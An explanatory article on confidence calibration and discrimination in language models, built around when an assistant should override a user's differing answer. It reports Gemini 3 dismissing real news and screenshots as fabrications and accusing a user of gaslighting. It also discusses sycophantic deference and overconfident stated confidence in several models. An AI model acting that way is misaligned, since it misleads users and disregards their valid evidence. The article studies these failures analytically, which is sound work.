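# Calibration and discrimination: what an AI assistant's confidence must be good for before it contradicts a user

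## The decision to contradict a user and the confidence it rests on

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a chat program that runs on a large language model. The model can attach to an answer a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence, that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers judge confidence mainly by two properties. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on average, so about 80 percent of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Discrimination means that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Multicalibration is a stricter form of calibration that requires the match to hold within many subgroups of cases as well as overall. These properties matter when people decide how far to rely on a model, and also in ordinary conversation, where users often state an answer of their own. When the user's answer differs from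 the model's, the assistant must either keep its answer or accept the user's. A common proposal is that it should keep its answer whenever its confidence is high enough.

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and disagreed with it about the date. Gemini 3 answered that it was still 2024, the last year its training data covered. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), when he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, it called them fabrications and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation in them. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that it accused him of gaslighting. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini 3 looked up the day's headlines, confirmed the date and apologized.

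The opposite failure is better known: the user objects to a correct answer, offers no reason, and the assistant drops it.

### Four outcomes

An override is a reply in which the assistant keeps or states its own answer even though the user has claimed a different one. Deference is a reply that goes along with the user's claim. There are four possible outcomes, depending on which reply the assistant gives and who was right.

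| | The model was right | The user was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Override** | Justified override | False override |
| **Deference** | Sycophantic deference | Justified deference |

Gemini 3's replies about the date were false overrides. A developer could eliminate false overrides by training an assistant that always yields to the user, or eliminate sycophantic deference by training one that never does, but either choice would only replace one kind of error with the other. Milder forms of this trade-off also occur. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that the models that adopted users' claims less often also tended to be slower to accept corrections from sources described as reliable.

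Sycophancy means going along with a user's belief because it is the user's, without evidence that supports it. This definition concerns why the assistant yielded, but the table sorts cases by outcome, so the label in the lower left cell does not fit every case there. If a user cites a good reference work that happens to contain a misprint, an assistant that accepts the citation ends up in that cell without having been sycophantic. An assistant can also be sycophantic and end up with the correct answer, if it drops a well-supported answer to agree with a user's correct but unsupported guess. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge whether the support available at the time warranted a change of answer, because the model has no access to the correct answer when it replies.

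In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) count as epistemic sycophancy any movement of a model's expressed support toward the user's apparent stance that goes beyond new evidence the user has supplied. By their definition, a patient who changes her mind after a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, because the diagnosis changed her evidence. OpenAI (2025) has a similar clause in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models ought to behave, which states that the assistant "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user." Because of the word "solely," the clause forbids only one reason for yielding and leaves open when the user's statement, or the fact that this particular user made it, is reason enough.

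An assistant can also reach a sensible belief through sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025), a framework that compares how models change their beliefs with what probability theory prescribes, found that some models revise too little when they meet new evidence. In those models, a pull toward the user's opinion can bring the final belief closer to the correct one and so hide the underlying fault. Neither how often an assistant agrees with its users nor how often it ends up right can therefore measure sycophancy.

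Replies in real conversations also come in more than two kinds. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sort them into seven, from a strong challenge through clarifying questions, neutral replies and silence on the point to explicit validation. They call a failure to challenge a claim that needs correction "inappropriate agreement" and a strong challenge to a valid claim "inappropriate pushback". Gemini 3 could have deferred and explained why, by replying that its data stopped in 2024 and that Karpathy was probably right. For a factual dispute, dividing replies into contradiction and deference still captures most of what matters, because by the end the assistant has backed either its own answer or the user's.

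### Where the confidence comes from

An override rule decides in each case whether the assistant overrides the user or defers to them. A rule that relies on confidence needs a numerical estimate of it, and developers have four common ways to get one.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The probabilities of the tokens in its answer measure how strongly the model favors that wording as a continuation of the text. On a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, this is close to measuring how strongly it favors the answer itself, but on an open question the probability is split among all the ways of phrasing the same answer. In *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on whether models can assess their own performance, Liu, Gani and colleagues caution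 that the later stage of training, in which human ratings shape a model's replies, can alter these probabilities and their connection to what the model writes.

A developer can ask the model to state how sure it is, as a number or a phrase. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, had models report a figure with each answer and divided it by 100. Botas and colleagues point out that the figure a model gives when asked need not match the confidence it conveys in ordinary prose. To measure the confidence conveyed in prose, they ask two other language models what a person who spoke that way would consider a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar if the claim is true. A price of 70 cents means a confidence of 0.7.

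One measure of confidence is the agreement between repeated samples. Because assistants usually pick tokens with some randomness, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. If seven runs out of ten end in the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This measures how stable the answer is, so a mistake that the model makes on every run scores 1. The scale is also coarse when there are few runs. With two runs, the most common answer can only score 0.5 or 1.

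While a model works out an answer, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. A researcher with access to these can record them for many questions, mark which answers were right, and train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones by their activations. The probe's output measures how closely the activations on a new question resemble those that accompanied right answers in the training set. The developer has to test how well that resemblance predicts a right answer on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

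Each method produces a number from 0 to 1, but that does not make the number a probability. Del and colleagues do not treat their two signals, the stated figure and the agreement between runs, as probabilities, because models often state their confidence on a skewed scale and agreement is too coarse. They test only discrimination, meaning whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. Different methods can also give conflicting results. Liu and colleagues report several studies in which leading models largely failed to express in words the uncertainty that other measurements revealed. An assistant could thus tell a user that it is certain while its answer changes from run to run, so a developer who builds a rule on "the model's confidence" has to specify which number that is.

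### The override rule

The rule follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the model is right and q the probability that the user is right, given everything known about the case. Let K be the loss from contradicting a user who was right, and D the loss from yielding when the model was right. There is no loss when the model contradicts the user and is right, or yields and the user is right.

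If the assistant overrides, it incurs the loss K whenever the user was right, so the expected loss is qK. If it defers, it incurs D whenever the model was right, so the expected loss is pD. Overriding is the better choice when the expected loss from deferring is the larger of the two:

pD > qK

The condition is equivalent to p/q > K/D, so only the ratio of the losses matters. If a false override causes three times the loss of a wrongful deference, the assistant should insist on the model's answer only if it is more than three times as probable as the user's.

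In a yes/no dispute one side must be right, so p + q = 1. Putting 1 − p in place of q gives pD > (1 − p)K, and rearranging gives the bar that p has to clear:

p > K/(K + D)

Let K be the loss from wrongly contradicting the user and D the loss from wrongly staying silent. The confidence the assistant needs before it contradicts the user is 0.5 when the losses are equal, 0.75 when K = 3D, and 0.9 when K = 9D. The threshold falls below 0.5 when wrongly staying silent is worse. Suppose a user is about to take a dose of medicine that may be dangerous, and staying silent about a real danger would do three times as much harm as a needless warning. The threshold is then 0.25, so an assistant that is 30% confident the dose is dangerous should speak up, even though the user is probably right. Pharmacists follow the same principle when they query an odd prescription. The decision therefore depends on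 the losses in each case as well as the probabilities, and a single fixed threshold for every conversation assumes that all disputes have the same stakes.

Many disputes are not of the yes/no kind. If the user says that a treaty dates from 1843 and the model's answer is 1848, both may be wrong, and p and q can add up to much less than 1. Take K = 3D again and let the model's answer have a probability of 0.5. If the user's date has a probability of 0.1, the ratio is five to one and the assistant should override. If the user's date has a probability of 0.3, the ratio is less than two to one and it should defer. The model's confidence is the same both times, and so no threshold on that number alone can get both cases right. (The calculation assumes that when neither side is right it makes no difference which wrong answer the assistant backs. That is a simplification, because even a mistaken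 objection may send the user off to check.)

"Everything known about the case" includes the fact that the user disagrees. Suppose the model's answer to a yes/no question has a probability of 0.9 of being right before the user says anything. The user then gives the opposite answer, and users like this one are right about such questions 80 percent of the time, independently of whether the model is. The probability that the model is right and the user wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that the user is right and the model wrong is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Exactly one of them must be right, so p is now 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. That is below the bar of 0.75, so the assistant should defer. If users of this kind were right only 60 percent of the time, p would be about 0.86 and the assistant should hold its ground. Deferring to the more reliable user treats the disagreement as evidence, whereas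 a sycophantic assistant would yield by the same amount whoever was speaking and whatever they knew.

Karpathy's exchange shows how far a confidence number can be from the p that the rule needs. People use models after their training data end, often by months or years, so a user who gives a later date than the data contain is almost always right. Say that q was 0.99, so that p was close to 0.01. Nobody published a confidence figure for Gemini 3's answer, but if it had been 0.95, a threshold of 0.75 would still have allowed the override. This conclusion would hold even if the screenshots were forged, because the argument from the training data does not depend on them.

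The rule requires two probabilities about the dispute at hand. A calibration score describes only one number, the model's confidence in its own answer, and only on average over a large set of questions, usually from a test that involved no users. A model could earn an excellent score on such a set and still assign 0.95 to the wrong year. We need to establish which properties a confidence number must have, and on which set of cases, before an assistant can use it in place of p and contradict the user.

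## Calibration: what agreement on average promises

A model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c, a fraction c of the answers with confidence c are correct. In symbols:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

The vertical bar means "given that". Weather forecasters have long judged themselves this way, by checking whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they gave a 30 percent chance of rain. Guo and colleagues tested the calibration of modern neural networks in 2017, and Kadavath and colleagues tested that of language models in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

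Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot be calibrated by itself. A model can also be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

To check calibration, a researcher needs to know the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was correct. Most benchmarks already supply both, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and computes the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal.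 Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, in which each bin counts in proportion to the answers it holds:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy of bin − confidence of bin|

Suppose a model has answered 500 questions and has used only three levels of confidence.

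| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.06. ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so it doesn't show that this model is underconfident at 0.60 and overconfident at the two higher levels. The sign matters for an override rule because overconfidence produces false overrides, while underconfidence makes the assistant give up answers it should have kept.

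The ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. A single bin for all confidence levels below 0.9 would hold 300 answers with an average confidence of 0.733, and 220 of them, also 0.733, would be right. The two errors would cancel, and the ECE would drop to 0.02 without any change in the model. Very narrow bins can raise the ECE. If all 500 confidence figures differed slightly and every answer had its own bin, each bin would have an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the ECE would be about 0.29. With bins that narrow, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a high ECE.

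Papers handle binning differently, so their calibration figures are only roughly comparable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bins with a smoothed curve. Binning is also harder when models state their confidence as a number, because they favor a few round values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most common values made up between 78 and 92 percent of each model's responses, which leaves most bins empty or nearly so.

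### What a threshold gains from calibration

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies people who make yes/no decisions with advice from a classifier. If the decision depends only on the classifier's confidence, and that confidence is calibrated, the best policy is to act whenever the confidence exceeds a fixed threshold.

Likewise, an override rule that uses only the model's confidence must treat all cases with the same confidence alike. Suppose the dispute is over a yes/no question and the user's chance of being right doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Then higher confidence always means better odds for the model, so if overriding is the better choice at 0.8, it is also better at 0.9. The best rule of this type is therefore to override above some threshold of confidence.

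Calibration lets the developer calculate the confidence threshold for overriding a user. As before, let K be the loss from a false override and D the loss from wrongly deferring. If users are only guessing, their disagreement carries no information, and the threshold is K/(K + D). If they are right 80 percent of the time, their disagreement divides the model's odds by four. With K = 3D, the odds must exceed three to one after that division, so they must exceed twelve to one before it, which puts the threshold at 12/13, or about 0.92.

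The calculation can give the wrong decision when the model is overconfident. Suppose the users of the model in the table are guessing and K = 10D, so the threshold is 0.91. Answers with a confidence of 0.95 exceed the threshold, but only 90 percent of them are right. Over 200 such disputes, the total loss would be 20 × 10D = 200D from always overriding and 180D from always deferring. The assistant would override in all 200 when it should defer.

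When a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten on average, counting the ones no user disputes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that trusting a classifier more as its confidence rises can fail as a policy once the person's own confidence enters the decision. In the cases they construct, the classifier is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is higher when the prediction is more likely to be true, yet every policy of this kind does worse than the best one. This happens because the classifier's confidence can be right on average over all levels of the person's confidence and still be wrong at each level.

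### The constant forecaster

A confidence score can also easily be calibrated but useless for choosing between cases. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. Its reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and its ECE is zero.

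Anyone can build a forecaster of this kind for any model by measuring the model's accuracy on past questions and attaching that figure to every new answer. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, so it is useless for deciding when to override users. If the figure is between 0.5 and 0.75, an assistant with a threshold of 0.75 would defer in every dispute, and one with a threshold of 0.5 would override the user in every dispute. The developer ends up with one of the two fixed policies that a case-by-case rule was supposed to improve on.

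One remedy is to use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The constant forecaster scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and a model that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would score 0. The constant forecaster can still be hard to beat. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared several leading models with a forecaster that always gave the base rate of 40 percent. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score, and only by a small margin.

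### Recalibration

A developer who finds that a model is overconfident can correct the numbers without changing the model. One method is Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt:

1. The developer collects questions with known answers that played no part in training, and records the model's confidence on each and whether it was right.
2. She converts each confidence c into log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line and puts 0.5 at zero.
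3. She looks for two numbers, a and b, that make the formula 1/(1 + e^−(a × log-odds + b)) fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The usual measure of fit is the log loss, which penalizes a forecast heavily when it gave a low probability to what happened.
4. She keeps a and b fixed and applies the formula to every later answer.

For the 500 answers in the table, the best fit is a = 0.55 and b = 0.48. The formula moves 0.60 up to 0.67, 0.80 down to 0.78 and 0.95 down to 0.89, and the ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.02. (A proper test would use fresh answers instead of the ones that set a and b.)

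Recalibration does not change the order of the cases, because the formula is an increasing function of the original confidence as long as *a* is positive. A threshold of 0.85 on the new scale selects exactly the same answers as a threshold of 0.91 on the old one. The developer has the same threshold rules to choose from as before, but she can now tell which one suits the losses at stake.

If the original confidence has nothing to do with correctness, the best-fitting *a* is close to zero, and the formula gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. Platt scaling then turns a useless score into the constant forecaster, which has excellent calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that recalibration cannot restore information the scores no longer contain.

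Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities of all the options of a question together. The model computes a raw score for each option, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by the same number, T. A T above 1 evens out the probabilities, which reduces overconfidence, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The developer chooses the T that best fits the outcomes on held-out questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier studies consistently found temperature scaling the most effective recalibration method, though at least one concluded that it works less well than first reported.

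Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first within a question. With two options, it also preserves the order of confidence across questions. With more options, it can alter that order slightly, because the new confidence depends on how the model spread the rest of its probability. For example, suppose the model gives four options 0.62, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12 on one question, and 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 on another. With T = 2, confidence in the leading option drops from 0.62 to 0.42 on the first question but only from 0.60 to 0.49 on the second, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

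### How well calibrated recent models are

Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey. The published measurements mostly come from outside researchers and lag behind the newest models.

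Stated confidence has received the most attention. Dai and Wang asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Average ECE ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those. Because a confidence of 100 meets any threshold, an assistant that relied on this number would never defer on those questions, though about one answer in five was wrong.

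The range in *ConfidenceBench* is wider. Its 200 private questions include some that a model can hardly answer except by guessing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. GPT-5 at its standard setting had an ECE of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. On the prediction-market questions, every model was overconfident, with ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 did best in one study and worst in another. The reasoning settings may account for part of the gap, but the contrast fits the definition of calibration as a property of a model on a particular set of questions.

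The evidence for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is thin. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave it 41 tasks in finance and insurance, three times each, along with the documents that held the answers. The model stated a confidence of 90 or more on all 123 answers, 98.5 on average, and got 82.9 percent of them right. This is a small study by one author at a company, and he says several of its conclusions depend on his lenient grading. Even so, the model behaved almost like a forecaster that always states the same confidence, and that confidence was about 16 points too high.

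Token probabilities are no better calibrated. Xie and colleagues measured five open models on seven benchmarks, using the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. The average ECE ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. ECE also varied by subject within one model, with Qwen3-4B at 0.069 on school mathematics and 0.255 on trivia. Müller and colleagues, who tested up to 20 open models on science and mathematics, found that many of those trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one option whatever the question. They warn that ECE can miss this, because it is low when the scores cluster near the model's average accuracy, even if they are almost constant.

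Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations or on its written reasoning have not solved the problem either. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained more than ten kinds of classifier on questions from ten datasets and tested them on six others. The lowest average ECE was 0.148, and a different method was best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

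Agreement between repeated samples has the best calibration record, though the studies conflict. Müller and colleagues drew ten replies to each prompt and found that agreement was the only well-calibrated source of confidence among the four they compared, including for models trained to follow instructions. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 and found good calibration in base models, which have only learned to predict text, when the answers were short. But many instruction-trained models were overconfident, and calibration on mathematics broke down when the models reasoned step by step. The two studies used different tasks and measures. Müller and colleagues base their main comparison of methods on the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which stays high when a model is overconfident by a constant amount. A developer who needs a confidence of 0.9 to mean 90% accuracy should therefore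 give more weight to Nakkiran and colleagues' stricter test.

### Before and after preference training

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the stage of training before preference training favors calibration. In that stage, a base model learns by lowering its prediction error on text. If it were right only 60 percent of the time when it was 70 percent confident, it could lower that error by being less confident in those cases, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Preference training shapes an assistant's replies by rewarding those that raters prefer, so it applies no such correction.

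According to Xiao and colleagues, when 70 percent of raters prefer one reply and 30 percent another, the trained model tends to favor the popular reply by much more than 70 to 30. This skew carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. The preference-trained models they tested had an ECE between 14 and 20 percent. Further training on subject-specific questions and answers, with an added penalty for miscalibration in some versions, cut this to between 2 and 7 percent.

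Two experiments compare kinds of training more directly. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained on example replies were better calibrated than a third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 after training on example answers, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. They write in their abstract that DPO and reinforcement learning "degraded confidence reliability", but on this measure both improved it a little, which they attribute to higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the result is good evidence that training on example answers repairs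 calibration but weak evidence that reinforcement learning damages it.

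## Discrimination: telling right answers from wrong ones

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 750 right. The flat model is a constant forecaster and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. The sorting model gives 0.95 to 500 answers, of which 475 are right, and 0.55 to the other 500, of which 275 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But 225 of the sorting model's 250 errors are among the answers with a confidence of 0.55, so a developer knows where to look for most of them, while the flat model's confidence doesn't help locate its errors.

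### Murphy's split of the Brier score

Unlike ECE, the Brier score separates the two models. The flat model scores 0.1875 and the sorting model scores 0.1475, where lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts, which shows where such a difference comes from. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), his version refined earlier splits by Sanders and Murphy and is now standard.

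*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few steps. Take all the answers with the same confidence c, and let r be the fraction of them that are right. Each right answer adds (1 − c)² to the score and each wrong one adds c², so the average for this group is

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (c − r)² + r(1 − r)

The term (c − r)² is the squared calibration gap, and r(1 − r) is what would remain if the developer corrected the confidence from c to r. Averaged over all answers, these two terms are the split that Sanders had proposed, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out. Murphy divided the second term further. If m is the model's overall accuracy and w the share of answers at each level of confidence, the average of r(1 − r) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of r, and the whole score becomes

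Brier score = Σ w(c − r)² − Σ w(r − m)² + m(1 − m)

The three parts are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, so a high value means bad calibration and the best value is zero. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between levels of confidence. It lowers the score, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and it equals the score of the model's constant forecaster.

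For both imaginary models, reliability is 0 and uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The flat model has only one confidence level, and its accuracy at that level is its overall accuracy, so its resolution is 0. The sorting model's resolution is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.75)² + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.75)² = 0.04, which is the whole difference between 0.1875 and 0.1475.

Resolution depends on r and m but not on c, so recalibration does not change it as long as different confidence levels stay different. Recalibration can only reduce the reliability term. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the method with the highest resolution, 0.064, also had a reliability term of about 0.07. The two terms nearly cancel, so its raw Brier score was about the same as a constant forecaster's. A developer comparing raw scores could easily reject this method, although recalibration would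 remove most of the reliability penalty and keep the resolution.

ECE is no better as a guide. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a stated confidence, a signal from inside the model and a signal based on consensus in its behavior. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but the behavioral signal had more than twice the resolution of the stated one. (These pooled figures come from a different set of questions for each signal, which may explain part of the gap.)

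Equal Brier scores also do not imply equal discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, although Gemini was right on 82.7 percent of the questions and Claude on 76.0 percent. A constant forecaster, which gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy, would have scored 0.143 for Gemini and 0.182 for Claude. Gemini's confidence improved on that score by 0.040 and Claude's by 0.079, so Claude's confidence was more informative about which of its answers were right.

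In 1983, the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg proposed a way to compare calibrated forecasters without choosing a score. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if anyone could produce the second's forecasts by blurring the first's, without looking at the outcomes. Replacing every 0.95 and 0.55 with 0.75 turns the sorting model into the flat one, but nobody can recover the original values from the 0.75s. The more refined forecaster does at least as well on every proper scoring rule, meaning a score that rewards a forecaster for giving its true probability. Some pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked this way, because each has information the other lacks.

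### AUROC

Papers on language models more often report the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The sorting model's 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones form 750 × 250 = 187,500 pairs.

| Right answer's confidence | Wrong answer's confidence | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 475 × 225 = 106,875 | 1 |
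| 0.95 | 0.95 | 475 × 25 = 11,875 | ½ |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 275 × 225 = 61,875 | ½ |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 275 × 25 = 6,875 | 0 |

The credits add up to 143,750, and dividing by 187,500 gives an AUROC of about 0.77. Every pair is a tie for the flat model, so its AUROC is 0.50.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If the sorting model gave 0.99 and 0.98 in place of 0.95 and 0.55, its AUROC would still be 0.77, but its ECE would rise to 0.235 and its Brier score to 0.24, worse than the flat model's. Microsoft-Decision-1 showed the same pattern on a test in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), with an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. Its confidence was useful for ranking its answers but far too high, which a developer can fix by recalibration.

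Like AUROC, resolution ignores the confidence figures themselves, but it cannot exceed the uncertainty term. A model that is right 98 percent of the time therefore has a resolution of at most 0.0196, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while its AUROC can still reach 1. Unlike AUROC, resolution also doesn't measure whether higher confidence goes with more accurate answers. If the sorting model swapped its two figures and gave 0.55 to its best answers, its resolution would stay at 0.04, but its AUROC would fall to 0.23.

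AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an override rule with fixed losses uses only one. A third calibrated model might give a confidence of 1 to 400 answers, all of them right, and 0.583 to the other 600, of which 350 are right. Its AUROC is the same as the sorting model's. If the assistant may contradict users only when it is at least 98 percent sure, the third model has 400 answers that qualify and the sorting model has none. At a threshold of 90 percent, the sorting model has 500 and the third model still has 400. Neither model is more refined than the other in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, so which one is better depends on the threshold. How much either would gain by overriding users also depends on how often those users are right.

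*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports a higher AUROC for Solar Decide than for Kev 4B, 0.811 against 0.784. But Solar Decide gave a confidence of at least 0.90 to 1,017 of its 1,273 answers, and 10.8 percent of those were wrong. Kev 4B gave that much confidence to only 199 answers, and 3.0 percent of those were wrong. A developer who accepted answers from both models at a threshold of 0.90 would therefore get an error rate more than three times as high from Solar Decide, despite its better AUROC.

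### Meta-d′ and metacognitive information

Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and have long known that it depends on how good a person is at the task itself. The standard correction for this comes from signal detection theory, which Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied to language models in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. Signal detection theory represents the model's evidence as a position on a line, with positive sentences forming one bell curve and negative sentences another. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′. It can be calculated from how often the model answers "positive" to positive sentences and how often it does so to negative ones. If those rates are 84 percent and 16 percent, d′ is about 2. When the curves are far apart,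 most right answers come from evidence well away from the boundary between them and most errors from evidence close to it, so distance from the boundary is a good basis for confidence. When the curves overlap heavily, right and wrong answers come from similar evidence, and even confidence scores that made the best possible use of that evidence would have a low AUROC.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who used all the available evidence to rate confidence, would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means that some of the evidence behind the answers did not reach the confidence ratings.

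Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model did 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's ratings lost some of the evidence behind its answers. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but the AUROC did, and it rose and fell with d′. DeepSeek also had a higher AUROC on the positive-or-negative task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task, because DeepSeek's task was easier for it, but DeepSeek's M-ratio was lower.

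An override rule depends on total discrimination, which AUROC measures, because a false override does the same harm whether the model had poor evidence or used good evidence badly. The M-ratio helps decide what to fix, because a ratio near 1 means that better confidence ratings would gain little and the model needs more evidence.

Meta-d′ does not work for open questions, such as who wrote a certain novel, because d′ requires a choice between two alternatives (Cacioli, 2026, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*). Using "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives does not solve the problem, because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli used the ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper.

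He replaced it with a measure from information theory, which Peter Dayan proposed in 2023. It starts from the entropy of correctness, which is how uncertain one is, before seeing the confidence, that an answer is right. For a model that is right 75 percent of the time, this is 0.81 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Given the sorting model's confidence, the entropy is 0.29 bits for answers at 0.95 and 0.99 bits for answers at 0.55, an average of 0.64. The confidence therefore removes 0.17 of the 0.81 bits, or 21 percent, while the flat model's confidence removes none. This share, called normalized metacognitive information, works for any kind of question. Small samples inflate it, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence figures among the answers, measured the information that appeared by chance, and subtracted it.

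He tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven levels of randomness, 224,000 answers in all. He measured each answer's confidence by the average log-probability of its tokens. On the trivia questions, the share ranged from 15 percent for Gemma-2, whose confidence was the least informative, to 30 percent for the base version of Llama-3, whose confidence was the most informative. When he kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose most for the base Llama-3, from 47.8 to 74.0 percent, and least for Gemma-2, from 62.7 to 80.1 percent.

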